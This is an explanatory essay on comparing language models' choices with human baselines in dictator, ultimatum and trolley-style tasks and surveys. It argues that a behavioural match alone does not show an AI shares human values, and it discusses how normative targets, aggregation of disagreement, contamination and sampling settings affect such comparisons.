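# Comparing an AI's choices with human choices: what a match does and does not show about its values

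## What is compared, and what a match is taken to show

Researchers compare AI systems with people by giving both the same games, survey questions or moral dilemmas and measuring how closely the answers agree. Some want to know whether an AI could replace human participants in an experiment. Others want to know what the AI is like, and some of them read a close match as a sign that it shares human values.

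The dictator game is a convenient example because it has only one move. One person, the "dictator", receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. A dictator who cared only about money would give nothing. People give away about 28% on average, according to a 2011 meta-analysis by the economist Christoph Engel that many AI studies use as their reference point. Engel also found that giving depends on who the participants are and how anonymous they are, and that it tends to fall as the sum grows.

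Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, had eight language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, play the game. They wrote the instruction in ten neutral wordings and ran each one ten times, which gave up to 100 answers per model in each setting. Most models usually split the money evenly. The DeepSeek and Claude models almost always did, the Grok, Gemini and Llama models often gave away more than half, and only a small Qwen model tended to keep more for itself.

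Those models are old by now, but the gap has not closed. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve openly downloadable models, most of them small, and found none whose average giving was within five percentage points of the human average of 28%. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, tested much newer systems, among them versions of GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on five games, including this one. Averaged over the games, the models' answers clustered around the most common human answer and missed much of the variation in human answers.

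A *choice distribution* is the share of choices each option receives when a question is asked many times. The human distribution usually comes from asking many people once each, while the AI's comes from asking one system repeatedly. As Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Turing Test*, the human distribution therefore shows how people differ from one another, and the AI's shows how much a single system varies from run to run.

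The *human baseline* is the set of choices, made by a stated group of people under stated conditions, that researchers compare with the AI's. For their games, Mei and colleagues used the choices of 88,595 people, mostly college and high-school students, who had played on a classroom economics platform. A sizeable share of them gave nothing in the dictator game, which the two ChatGPT versions in the study never did. Comparing only averages would hide this difference, because an AI that gave exactly 28% on every run would match the human average even though its choices were distributed very differently.

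*Behavioural alignment* is similarity between an AI's choices and a human baseline. In AI safety, "alignment" more often means that an AI's aims fit what people want from it, but behavioural alignment implies nothing about aims or motives. It also differs from representational alignment, which *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) describes as similarity between the internal states of two systems. *Values* are what an agent cares about and would act on across situations, including ones that nobody has tested yet. An even split in the dictator game is a choice, and it reflects a value only if the AI cares about the other player's share and would still do so in a situation that looks nothing like the game.

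### How a language model produces a choice

A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary, a word or part of a word, comes next. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Because the pick is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. When it is near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token. Einwiller and colleagues set it to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

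Researchers can estimate a choice distribution by counting the answers from many runs, or calculate it from the model's probabilities if they have access to them. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, stopped the text just before the word that states the decision and used only the probabilities of words that count as answers. Suppose the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 on other words. The share for "accept" is then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60. This share means little if most of the probability is on other words, so Shapira and colleagues dropped any comparison in which either model put, on average, less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers.

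A model that writes out its reasoning first has no single probability of this sort, because its answer depends on the reasoning it produces in each run. The practical method for such a model is to repeat the question and count the answers. By contrast, decision models, a new type of system that Saxena and colleagues tested alongside ordinary language models, return a probability for each option and write no text.

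How the model was trained also matters. A *base model* has learned only to predict text, so when given the rules of a game, it continues them as some document might. A *post-trained model* has been trained further to follow instructions and to give answers that raters prefer or that fit written principles. Public chatbots are post-trained, and most comparisons with people use post-trained models.

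The choice between a base model and a post-trained one can change the result. Shapira and colleagues paired 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same makers and used each to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. The base model's predictions were closer to the human decisions in 213 of 235 comparisons. In games played only once, the post-trained versions predicted better about four times as often as the base models. Both results concern prediction, and a model that predicts human play well could still play quite differently itself.

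### The other games

Four more games recur in this literature. The table gives their rules and the human reference values that Bin Tareaf collected from published experiments. It includes the dictator game for comparison.

| Game | Rules | Human reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | One player divides a sum with another, who has no say. | Gives 28% |
| Ultimatum | A proposer offers a split; if the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. | Offers 40%; responders reject 16% of offers |
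| Trust | An investor passes on part of a sum, which triples on the way; the receiver decides how much to return. | Sends 50%; receivers return 37% of what they could |
| Public goods | Each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pool, which pays out equally to everyone. | Contributes about 50% in the first round and 15% in the tenth |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting pays each of them more whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. | Cooperates 20–50% of the time, depending on the study |

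In all five games, people depart from what a purely self-interested player would do. In the ultimatum game, a self-interested responder would accept any positive offer, since rejecting it leaves them with nothing, but people turn down low offers. In Bin Tareaf's version of the public goods game, four players each get back 0.4 points for every point in the pool. A player who contributes a point therefore loses 0.6 points, while the group as a whole gets back 1.6. A self-interested player would keep everything, but people start by giving about half.

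These departures make the games appealing for studying an AI. A system that only calculated the most profitable move would choose differently from a person. But there are many published descriptions of the experiments, and a system that had learned from them might choose much as people do.

### From Turing's test to simulated participants

Judging a machine by how closely its behaviour resembles a person's goes back to Alan Turing, who proposed the "imitation game" in 1950. In the game, an interrogator holds written conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine succeeds if the interrogator cannot reliably pick it out.

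In 2023 the economist John Horton proposed, in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, that researchers treat language models as participants in economic experiments. The researcher gives a model an endowment and preferences, describes the situation and records its choice. Horton called the simulated participant *homo silicus*. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a paper on bargaining between AI agents, reports that this approach reproduced several well-known findings. It also notes that Horton's proposal raised the question of what a model's behaviour in an economic game is evidence of.

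Lisa Argyle and colleagues applied a similar idea to surveys in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave a model the background of a survey respondent, such as age, gender and party, and had it answer as that person might. They repeated this with many backgrounds to simulate groups. Horton wanted to recover the findings of experiments, while Argyle and colleagues wanted to reproduce the spread of opinion within a particular group. According to the literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models conditioned this way can reproduce the response distributions of human subgroups, though the results are sensitive to the prompt and the sample.

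Mei and colleagues then returned to Turing's test, replacing conversation with choices in games. In their lecture slides, *AI Behavioral Science*, they propose both using AI to study people and using games to find out whether an AI is trustworthy, altruistic or averse to risk. When games are used for the second purpose, a match with human choices becomes evidence about the AI, as well as a test of it as a research tool.

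### Three claims that a match may support

Some people conclude from a match that the AI can stand in for people in research. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe the usual procedure, in which researchers check an AI against human answers in one setting and then use it alone in a related setting where they have no human answers. In some studies of trust games, for example, researchers found that a model reproduces the main effects seen in people and proposed using it to study human trust more broadly. This claim requires the AI's answers to keep agreeing with what people would have done in the untested setting, whatever its motives and however it arrived at those answers.

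A match may also be taken to show that an AI represents a population's views. For this claim, the spread of answers matters as much as the most common one. If 60% of a country favours a policy and an AI favours it on every run, the AI agrees with the majority but leaves out the other 40%. An AI can also resemble one population and misrepresent another. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Asseri and Asseri, *Calibrated to Whom?*, which found that Jev, a popular decision model, defaults to American values on a standard cross-cultural questionnaire. Anyone who says an AI is representative therefore has to say whose views they mean and show that the baseline comes from those people. The AI's own motives are again irrelevant, because something can represent a population's views without having motives, as an accurate opinion poll does.

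The remaining claim, and the one that bears on safety, is that the AI has acceptable values. Xu and colleagues come close to making it. They measured whether image-recognition systems and people make the same mistakes, such as mistaking a bear for a cat. They offered such measures as a way to establish trust in AI systems and as groundwork for "a new approach to value alignment". They reason that similar errors suggest similar ways of deciding, and that systems which resemble people more closely deserve more trust.

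This claim requires, among other things, a judgement that the human choices are themselves an acceptable standard. Even in the dictator game, a model can match people more closely by being less generous. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave away 46.4% on average under a neutral prompt and 22.1% when the prompt cast it as a selfish decision-maker. The selfish version is closer to the human figure of 28%.

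The further premise, which the other two claims don't need, is that whatever produces the AI's human-like choices in the test is something it cares about and would go on acting on elsewhere. A choice alone doesn't establish this, for an AI or for a person. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that researchers have interpreted human giving in the dictator game as altruism, adherence to a fairness norm or concern for one's self-image. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that an AI's even split may also reflect biases from training, the absence of any self-interest to overcome, or a habit of treating fairness as the safe answer. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a general pattern that the model has learned for social decisions from a response to cues in one particular task. Only the general pattern would help much in predicting what the model will do next.

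A closer fit does not show that an AI shares people's values either. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model with graded traits, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5", and adjusted the grades until its choices resembled those of 78,657 people in ten game roles. The fit was close for most roles, but they caution that a good fit does not by itself show that the model has captured people's motivations, and they do not treat the trait names as explanations of people's choices. Inferring an AI's motives from its resemblance to people goes in the opposite direction, from people to the model, but it also requires inferring what produced the choices from the choices themselves.

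## Choosing the standard: what people do, what they approve of, or what they want from an AI

Before asking what lies behind an AI's choices, a researcher has to decide what to compare them with and whether a closer match is better. The *normative target* is the standard an AI's choices ought to meet. Anyone who calls the AI system closest to a human baseline the best is using that baseline as the normative target, which may be right but needs an argument.

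LaCroix (2026) holds that judging whether a system is aligned requires specifying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. A behavioural alignment score measures the degree. The researcher has already chosen the other two by deciding whose answers to collect and what to ask.

### What people do, approve of and would want on reflection

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel listed several things an AI might follow. They include a person's revealed preferences, which are shown by their choices, and their informed preferences, which they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned well. They also include the person's interests, meaning what is good for them whether or not they want it, and values, meaning the standards of right and wrong that a person or a society holds. This sense of "values" is narrower than "what an agent cares about", since people also care about many things unrelated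 to morality.

Suppose a smoker asks an AI to do the weekly shopping. Their past orders include cigarettes. If they thought it over, they would rather quit, but only to save money. Quitting would also improve their health, whatever they thought about it. They believe it is wrong to sell cigarettes to teenagers. That belief doesn't help the AI with this week's order, but it would matter a good deal if the AI were running the shop.

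Economic games record what people choose, and there are two problems with using those choices as a target. First, people do things they don't approve of. Someone who keeps all the money in the dictator game may well think they ought to have shared it. Second, people choose under pressures that an AI may not face. People give away 28% on average in the dictator game, which partly reflects how much of their own money they are willing to give up, but an AI dividing someone else's money gives up none of its own. A better baseline for that task would be how people divide money in which they have no stake.

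Researchers can instead ask people what someone should do, or whether an act is permissible. Post-training already pulls chatbots towards the answers people approve of. But people can approve of an act without giving anything up. Someone can say in a survey that the dictator in a dictator game should split the money evenly, and then keep most of it when they play that role themselves.

Informed preferences would be a better guide than either if they were easier to measure. A researcher can give participants the relevant facts and time to think, then ask them again. But someone still has to decide which facts are relevant and how much thought is enough, and those decisions can change the answer.

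*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against aligning AI with preferences of any kind, because they leave out the content of people's values. Two people may both turn down a low offer in the ultimatum game, one out of anger and the other because they believe in equal shares, but they would choose differently if the offer were unfair to somebody else. The paper proposes aligning an AI with standards that suit its social role. People already hold one another to such standards. A judge who favoured friends as much as most people do would be a bad judge, even though the behaviour is normal.

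### Whether people hold machines to a different standard

If the standard depends on the role, people may want an AI to choose differently from a person in the same situation. The philosopher Markus Kneer calls this a *value fork*. In the abstract for a 2025 seminar at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Kneer separates whether ordinary people want a fork from whether one would be justified, which a survey of what people want can't settle.

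Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested whether these standards differ by giving 1,002 US adults a version of the trolley problem. Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering and is heading for a wall. Diverting it onto a side rail would save them but kill another miner working there. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen. In the last version, participants instead judged whether engineers may program a robot to divert the train, and whether they should.

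| Whom the participants judged | Permissible | Should |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman at the switch | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot at the switch | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, with a mention that the company's engineers programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Most people in every group favoured diverting the train. They judged the repairman and the robot similarly, but fewer approved of diverting it when the story mentioned the engineers. Chen and Xie describe this as a shift towards deontological judgement, which gives weight to rules such as the ban on killing even when breaking them would save more lives.

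They conclude that an AI developer has three possible targets: how a person ought to act in the situation, how an AI ought to act in it, and how a designer ought to program an AI to act in it. A developer could meet people's expectations of the robot and still build a system that those people find inappropriate once they learn that someone designed it to behave that way.

The evidence that people hold designers to a separate standard is mixed. The share who said "should" was 13.4 percentage points lower for the engineers than for the robot whose programmers went unmentioned (p = 0.001). But it was only 7.8 points lower for the engineers than for the repairman, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058 against 0.05). On permissibility, the engineers were about 8 points below both the repairman and the robot, right at that threshold.

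The experiment also does not prove that people hold the repairman and the robot to the same standard. The share who said "should" was 5.6 points higher for the robot. With about 250 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is roughly 7.5 points either way, so a true difference of as much as 13 points would fit the data.

The clearest result may be that mentioning the robot's engineers lowered the share of participants who found diverting the train permissible by 9.2 percentage points, and the share who said the robot should do it by 10.4. Both drops were statistically significant, even though the mention told participants little they couldn't have worked out, since somebody programs every robot. People asked what an AI should do will therefore answer differently depending on whether the question reminds them that people built it.

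Chen and Xie offer two explanations. One is that programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing rule, and people may object to the rule more than to the single act. The other is that people may object to leaving such decisions to a machine at all. When Chen and Xie had a language model sort the participants' written reasons, this second objection was the main theme for 7.6% of those who read about the robot alone and 12.4% of those who judged it after reading about its programmers. It was the main theme for only 5.6% of those judging the engineers, so it is unlikely to be the full explanation.

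The worry about standing rules applies directly to a deployed AI. A repairman faces the switch once, but a language model may face the same kind of question thousands of times, so its distribution of choices is in effect a policy. That is a reason to ask people about the policy as well as the act. But Chen and Xie did not say whether the engineers had written explicit rules for the robot or trained it on data, as developers do with language models. People may judge the two differently.

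Even approval can mean different things. Of the 333 participants who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 said that it should happen anyway. Whether a researcher counts those 89 as approving depends on whether the study asks what is permissible or what should happen.

Kneer and Juri Viehoff's *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (2025) found that people hold AI and humans to different standards. Chen and Xie report that participants in the study judged how to share out scarce resources, and were more likely to say that an AI should put fairness above total welfare than that a human should. For example, a hospital with one dose of a drug might have to choose between giving two patients an equal chance of receiving it and giving it to the one who would benefit more.

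The two studies disagree on whether people expect something different from an AI than from a human when the story leaves out the AI's designers, possibly because they used different dilemmas. Kneer and Viehoff thought a difference was unlikely in standard dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, because most people already favour saving the larger number whoever is acting. Other studies have found a difference in the opposite direction: people expected AI agents to be more willing than humans to do whatever saves the most lives. No general correction can turn a baseline for humans into a target for machines, so researchers have to ask people about the kind of decision the AI will actually make.

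### What people ask for when the question is open

Dilemmas restrict people to the options a researcher thought of. In the PRISM survey, 1,500 English-speaking online workers across 75 countries instead described in a few sentences how an AI should always behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, with 49% of respondents asking for it, followed by a mix of helpfulness, friendship and love, at 23%.

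People who asked for truthfulness also meant different things by it. Some wanted claims backed by sources or expert consensus. Others wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds, and some wanted the AI to give unpopular views they thought it was holding back. An AI that stuck to expert consensus would please the first group and annoy the last.

Respondents disagreed about how human an AI should seem. Of the 229 who brought it up, 57% wanted it to seem human, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed views. Those in favour asked for warmth, natural conversation or empathy, and a few wanted empathy even though they knew it would be an illusion. Those against wanted the AI to keep its distance, or worried that it would replace human relationships. This matters for comparisons with human choices because some people do not want an AI that behaves like a person, however well it does so.

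Respondents also disagreed about safety restrictions, which some saw as protection and others as censorship. Of those who mentioned the restrictions, 65% were in favour and 23% against. Many attached conditions, such as asking the AI never to sound human "unless otherwise asked". A single score for how human an AI seems would not capture that condition.

These figures are rough, and they are better evidence that people disagree about what they want from an AI than of how many hold each view. People wrote down whatever came to mind, so the 51% who did not mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Two human coders, working separately on a tenth of the answers, agreed only moderately on which values the answers expressed (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The sample also had few people from Africa, South America or most of Asia.

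PRISM participants also chatted with language models and chose between their answers, so we can compare what participants chose with what they said they wanted. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in 50 of these conversations. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two conversations, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. An AI trained on picks like these could become less truthful even when most of the people making them want the truth, though two cases are too few to show how common such picks are.

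Those users might have chosen differently if they had known about the errors, which is the argument for using informed preferences as the standard. But information doesn't always help. Another user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe, received correct answers and dismissed them as propaganda.

### Why an average need not be anyone's value

When people disagree in this way, the usual way to get a single target is to combine their answers by taking the mean, matching the proportion who gave each answer, or going with the majority. Each method can produce a result that none of those people believes.

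Suppose that in a dictator game with $100, half of a group give away nothing and the other half give $50. The mean gift is $25. An AI that gave $25 every time would match the mean exactly, even though nobody in the group gave that amount. The people who kept everything and the people who split the money evenly would both say the AI had chosen wrongly.

Copying the proportions avoids that problem but creates another. Suppose 60% of people think a robot should divert the train and 40% think it should not, and an AI diverts it at random on 60% of runs. Its choices match the human distribution, but each of these people thinks the robot should make the same choice every time in this situation. If we run the AI twice on the same case, its choices will differ 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4, doubled because either choice can come first).

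The coin-tossing AI matches the group's distribution perfectly, but it agrees with individual members less often than an AI that always diverts the train, which would agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. The coin-tossing AI agrees with a supporter on 60% of runs and with an opponent on 40%, so it agrees with a randomly chosen person 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

The 60/40 split could also be mistaken for doubt. A person who is 60% sure that the train should be diverted differs from a group in which 60% are sure it should be and 40% are sure it should not. Baum and Slavkovik's *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* makes a related distinction between combining the views of different people and combining different moral considerations within one decision. Neither the doubtful person nor the divided group thinks that an agent should toss a coin.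 We cannot tell from a record of the AI's choices which of them, if either, it resembles.

Majority voting also has a defect when the questions are connected. Suppose three people agree that an AI should withhold a piece of information if it is both dangerous and hard to find elsewhere, and should otherwise provide it, but they disagree about the facts.

| | Is it dangerous? | Is it hard to find elsewhere? | Are both true, so that the AI should refuse? |
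|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three is consistent. But an AI that took the majority's answer to every question would hold that the information is dangerous, that it is hard to find elsewhere, and that it is not both dangerous and hard to find elsewhere.

Copying the proportions question by question doesn't help. An AI could match the spread of answers to each question taken alone (its *marginal distribution*) by answering each question independently, saying yes to each of the first two in two runs out of three and to the last in one run out of three. It would say yes to both of the first two questions in 4/9 of runs, and then wrongly say no to the last in two thirds of those, which makes 8/27 of all runs. In the other 5/9 of runs, it would wrongly say yes to the last question a third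 of the time, which adds 5/27. So it would contradict itself in 13 runs out of 27, or 48% of the time, though Ana, Ben and Chloe never do.

This AI gets the *joint structure* wrong, which is the pattern by which answers to different questions go together within a person or a population. An AI could preserve it by picking one of the three people at random on each run and giving all of that person's answers. Each run would be consistent, but the AI would hold Ana's view on one run and Chloe's on the next.

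### When reproducing a disagreement is the right aim

However, an AI that reproduces a split may be representing the disagreement rather than claiming to hold either side's view, and doing so in proportion can be fair. If people split 60% to 40% on each of a hundred cases, a system that always followed the majority would never decide a case the minority's way, while one that followed the proportions would do so in about forty.

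People accept proportional solutions elsewhere. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) gives the example of dividing money between groups that want different things. The funder could give it all to the group with the best argument, divide it by each group's size and need, or bring the groups together to find a solution they could all accept. Money is easy to divide in proportion, but a train cannot be 60% diverted. The nearest equivalent is a lottery, in which two workers in exactly the same position could live or die by the draw. Someone may accept that because it gives both views some weight, but they would be relying on a further moral position, fairness between views, that the original 60/40 split does not contain.

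Whether to reproduce a split also depends on what the AI is for. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), distinguish three ways an AI can reflect a range of views.

*Distributional pluralism* means that an AI's answers, over many runs, occur in the same proportions as a population's. It suits simulated survey respondents, where the aim is to describe what people think. An AI that always gives the most defensible answer would not help a researcher who wants to know how a town would vote. Comparing the distributions of AI and human choices measures this form of pluralism more directly than any other. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that models can agree with people in clear cases and diverge from them in contested ones, so easy questions make distributional pluralism look more common than it is.

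*Overton pluralism* means giving the range of reasonable views in a single answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider acceptable in public debate. This approach suits advice on contested questions. Someone who asks an AI whether to donate a kidney to a stranger gains little from hearing one opinion drawn at random. About 10% of the PRISM respondents asked for something like this, such as multiple viewpoints or different sources. A test that forces the AI to choose between A and B cannot detect Overton pluralism, and an AI that explained why people choose each would lose marks. Surveys also cannot settle which views are reasonable enough to include, so someone has to decide.

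*Steerable pluralism* means that the AI can take on a particular perspective when asked. It suits a person or community that has already settled on a view, such as a religious school that wants a tutor to teach within its tradition. It also suits research on subgroups, where the AI's answers should be compared with the subgroup's, because a match with the whole population would mean the steering had failed. In PRISM, 12% of respondents wanted an AI that would adapt to the user or the context, while about 1% explicitly rejected this. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", which would let users adjust a model as long as they did not break the wider community's rules.

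The three standards can conflict in one system. An AI that answers a moral question with a different opinion on each run may be distributionally pluralistic, but a user who reads only one of those answers would not know there were others. An AI that always lists the main views would serve that user better but would be useless for simulating a voter.

None of these approaches settles what an AI should do when it has to act once on behalf of people who disagree. At the switch, the AI has to act, so it cannot just list the main views, and the miners have not all given it the same instructions. Gabriel and Keeling argue in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) that the right target in such cases is a set of principles produced by a fair process, because developers owe a justification to everyone the AI's actions affect, including people with different beliefs about what matters. On this view, human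 choices are at most an input to that process.

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine three methods now in use: crowdsourcing moral judgements, training on human feedback and training on written principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these gives good enough grounds for thinking that a controversial answer is correct, or makes it legitimate for the AI to act on it. Matching the distribution of human choices is most like crowdsourcing, so the same objection applies. If 60% of people would divert the train, that does not show that diverting it is right, or make it legitimate for an AI to do so when the other 40% never agreed to let a survey decide.

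## Collecting comparable choices from people and from the AI

Once researchers have chosen a standard, they need to collect answers from people and from the AI under the same conditions. This is hard because people take part once or twice, usually for money, and each has their own opinions. A language model can answer the same question thousands of times, and its training data may have described the experiment. Any of these differences can create a mismatch between the human and AI answers or hide one.

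### Choosing the people

The people surveyed need to belong to the group that the claim is about. Someone who says that an AI chooses as Americans do needs answers from Americans, and researchers often get them from paid online panels. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) used the Prolific panel to ask Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. The respondents were younger, richer and better educated than the country as a whole, so the researchers gave more weight to answers from under-represented groups until the sample matched US adults on age, gender, race, education and income. But weighting corrects only for what researchers measure. If people who answer surveys for money are also unusually patient, for example, the weighted answers will still overstate how patient Americans are.

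Researchers also have to decide whose answers to leave out. Abdel Haq and colleagues dropped 696 of the 3,746 surveys people completed in the first round, nearly a fifth. Most of the excluded participants had spent less than 30 seconds on at least one pair of stories, and the rest had failed a check for AI-written answers. Dropping hurried answers removes noise, but the people left in the baseline are then more careful than the public they represent.

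For some claims, the right comparison is with experts. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) studied how language models would behave if they replaced people in military decisions. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and had each team advise the US president in a fictional standoff with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In the first move, the team recommended when US forces could fire and how they could use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the team chose a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The two moves offered 21 possible actions, with no best answer.

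Three OpenAI models then simulated teams in the same scenario. GPT-3.5 took 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 took 10 and GPT-4o took 9. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that such a count can easily mislead.

Here, "about as often" means that the difference was not statistically significant, which is weaker than saying the models and the experts agreed. Because each team decided together, the study had 48 human results rather than 214. If half the teams took an action, the margin of error on that share is about 14 percentage points. The share of a model's 80 simulated games in which it took the action could differ from the teams' share by nearly 18 points without the difference being significant.

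The count also treats every action as equally important, although agreement on a dozen minor actions would not make up for a disagreement about when to shoot. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the new weapon do the targeting.

Stakes are harder to match. Economists usually pay participants according to their choices, so a generous choice costs them money, but an AI has no use for money. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 published experiments on language models. In four, the researchers described a payment that the model would never receive. In six, they mentioned no payment, and in two, they mentioned one for only some tasks.

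Researchers could instead ask people hypothetical questions, as they do with the AI, but people may describe the choice they would like to make rather than the one they would make. Real choices aren't always a better guide to what people want, though. As Abdel Haq and colleagues point out, economists estimate how much people value a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, even though the people who take those jobs aren't typical and most people judge small risks badly.

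The number of people limits what a comparison can show, however many times researchers run the AI. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) ran each of eight models 1,000 times on a game with ten possible answers and compared the results with those of 108 people from a 2012 experiment. For an answer that 10% of players give, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points for a model and 6 for the people, and running the model more times would reduce only the model's margin.

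Old human data have other drawbacks. Attitudes may have changed, and the results have had longer to get into training data. But new data may contain answers that participants got from an AI. In spring 2025, Abdel Haq and colleagues tested their own survey four times on Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. Each time, it failed a check that required it to remember an early instruction until much later in the survey. A more capable agent might pass. If AI-written answers get into a human baseline, an AI will match the baseline more closely without being any more like people.

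### Whether the AI has seen the answers

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included the test or its results. A model trained on reports that people give away 28% in the dictator game can repeat that figure, which shows only that it memorised the result. Contamination can also make a model's choices match human choices less closely, because a model that recognises a game from an economics textbook may give the textbook's self-interested answer.

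Gao and colleagues checked for memorization by asking each model 100 times to write out the rules of two games. The models got the rules right 75–100% of the time for the "beauty contest", a famous game in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. They almost never got the rules right for the 11–20 game, which is much less famous. Earlier studies had found that language models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, but most of the models Gao and colleagues tested reasoned less deeply than people in the 11–20 game. This suggests that memory had helped models in the beauty contest, though the two games also differ in other ways.

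A model that can correctly recite a game's rules has almost certainly seen them. Failing to recite them is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the model may still have picked up something about how people play.

A safer approach is to question the AI before anyone publishes the human results, as Abdel Haq and colleagues did. A research assistant wrote 28 stories, each describing a whole life in a few paragraphs, including the person's work, family, hobbies and death. The researchers then randomly varied five details: household income, age at death, year of death, whether the story mentioned hardship at work, and whether it mentioned good health. Pairing the stories gave 21,270 different choices.

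Each person saw six pairs and chose one option from each. About four weeks later, 2,162 of the participants gave usable answers to a second survey, which repeated one of their earlier pairs. GPT-5.4 received the same pairs with nearly the same instructions, plus a line telling it that it was an adult American. In one condition it had to answer immediately with a single letter, and in the other it could reason first.

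| Who made the two choices | Correlation | Chose the same life |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, answering at once | 0.33 | 66% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person, four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 twice, answering at once | 0.83 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 twice, reasoning first | 0.88 | 94% |

GPT-5.4's choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Anything that reliably picks the popular option has this advantage, which is why the AI that always diverted the train agreed with people more often than the one that tossed a coin.

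After allowing for this, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 correctly identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned first. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true figure could be 100%.

They also tested whether GPT-5.4 makes the same trade-offs as people, such as how much income someone would give up to live longer. To measure this, they estimated how strongly each detail affected the choices and divided that by the effect of income. When GPT-5.4 answered at once, it valued longevity about 45% more than people did and gave hardship at work about 31% less weight. When it reasoned first, it valued longevity about 127% more than people did and gave hardship about 75% more weight. Reasoning first therefore predicted people's choices better but gave worse estimates of their trade-offs. A researcher who had tried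 only one method would have reached a different view of how closely GPT-5.4 resembles people.

The timing makes it implausible that GPT-5.4 had memorised the survey's results. It could still have learned what Americans care about from novels, obituaries and online discussions, which is what the researchers hoped to find. But because they told it to answer as an American adult, the study shows how well it can represent Americans, not what it would choose if it were answering as itself.

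### Getting choices from the AI

How many times researchers should repeat a question depends on what they want to measure. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, asked each model to rate moral scenarios ten times, which is enough for a rough average but too few to find rare choices reliably. An option that a model picks on 5% of runs has a 60% chance of never appearing in ten runs.

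Reading the model's probabilities, when they are available, avoids this problem. Researchers can also ask the model for percentages, such as how many people out of 100 would reject a low offer in the ultimatum game. This takes only one run, but it produces the model's forecast of people's choices rather than its own choice.

Changing only the temperature can change the result. The program raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.36 and 0.16, so A's share rises to 0.36 / 0.52, or 69%. At a temperature of 2, it falls to 55%. By changing the temperature, a researcher could get any share for A between 50% and 100%. A match is therefore weak evidence if the researcher picked the temperature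 after seeing the human data.

There is no standard temperature for these experiments. Of the 12 that Wang and colleagues reviewed, three used a temperature of 0, five used 1 and one used 0.7. Two tried several values and found no significant difference. Leaving every model on its default doesn't make the conditions equal, because defaults differ between models. In the versions that Wang and colleagues tested, the default was 1 for GPT-4o and 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3.

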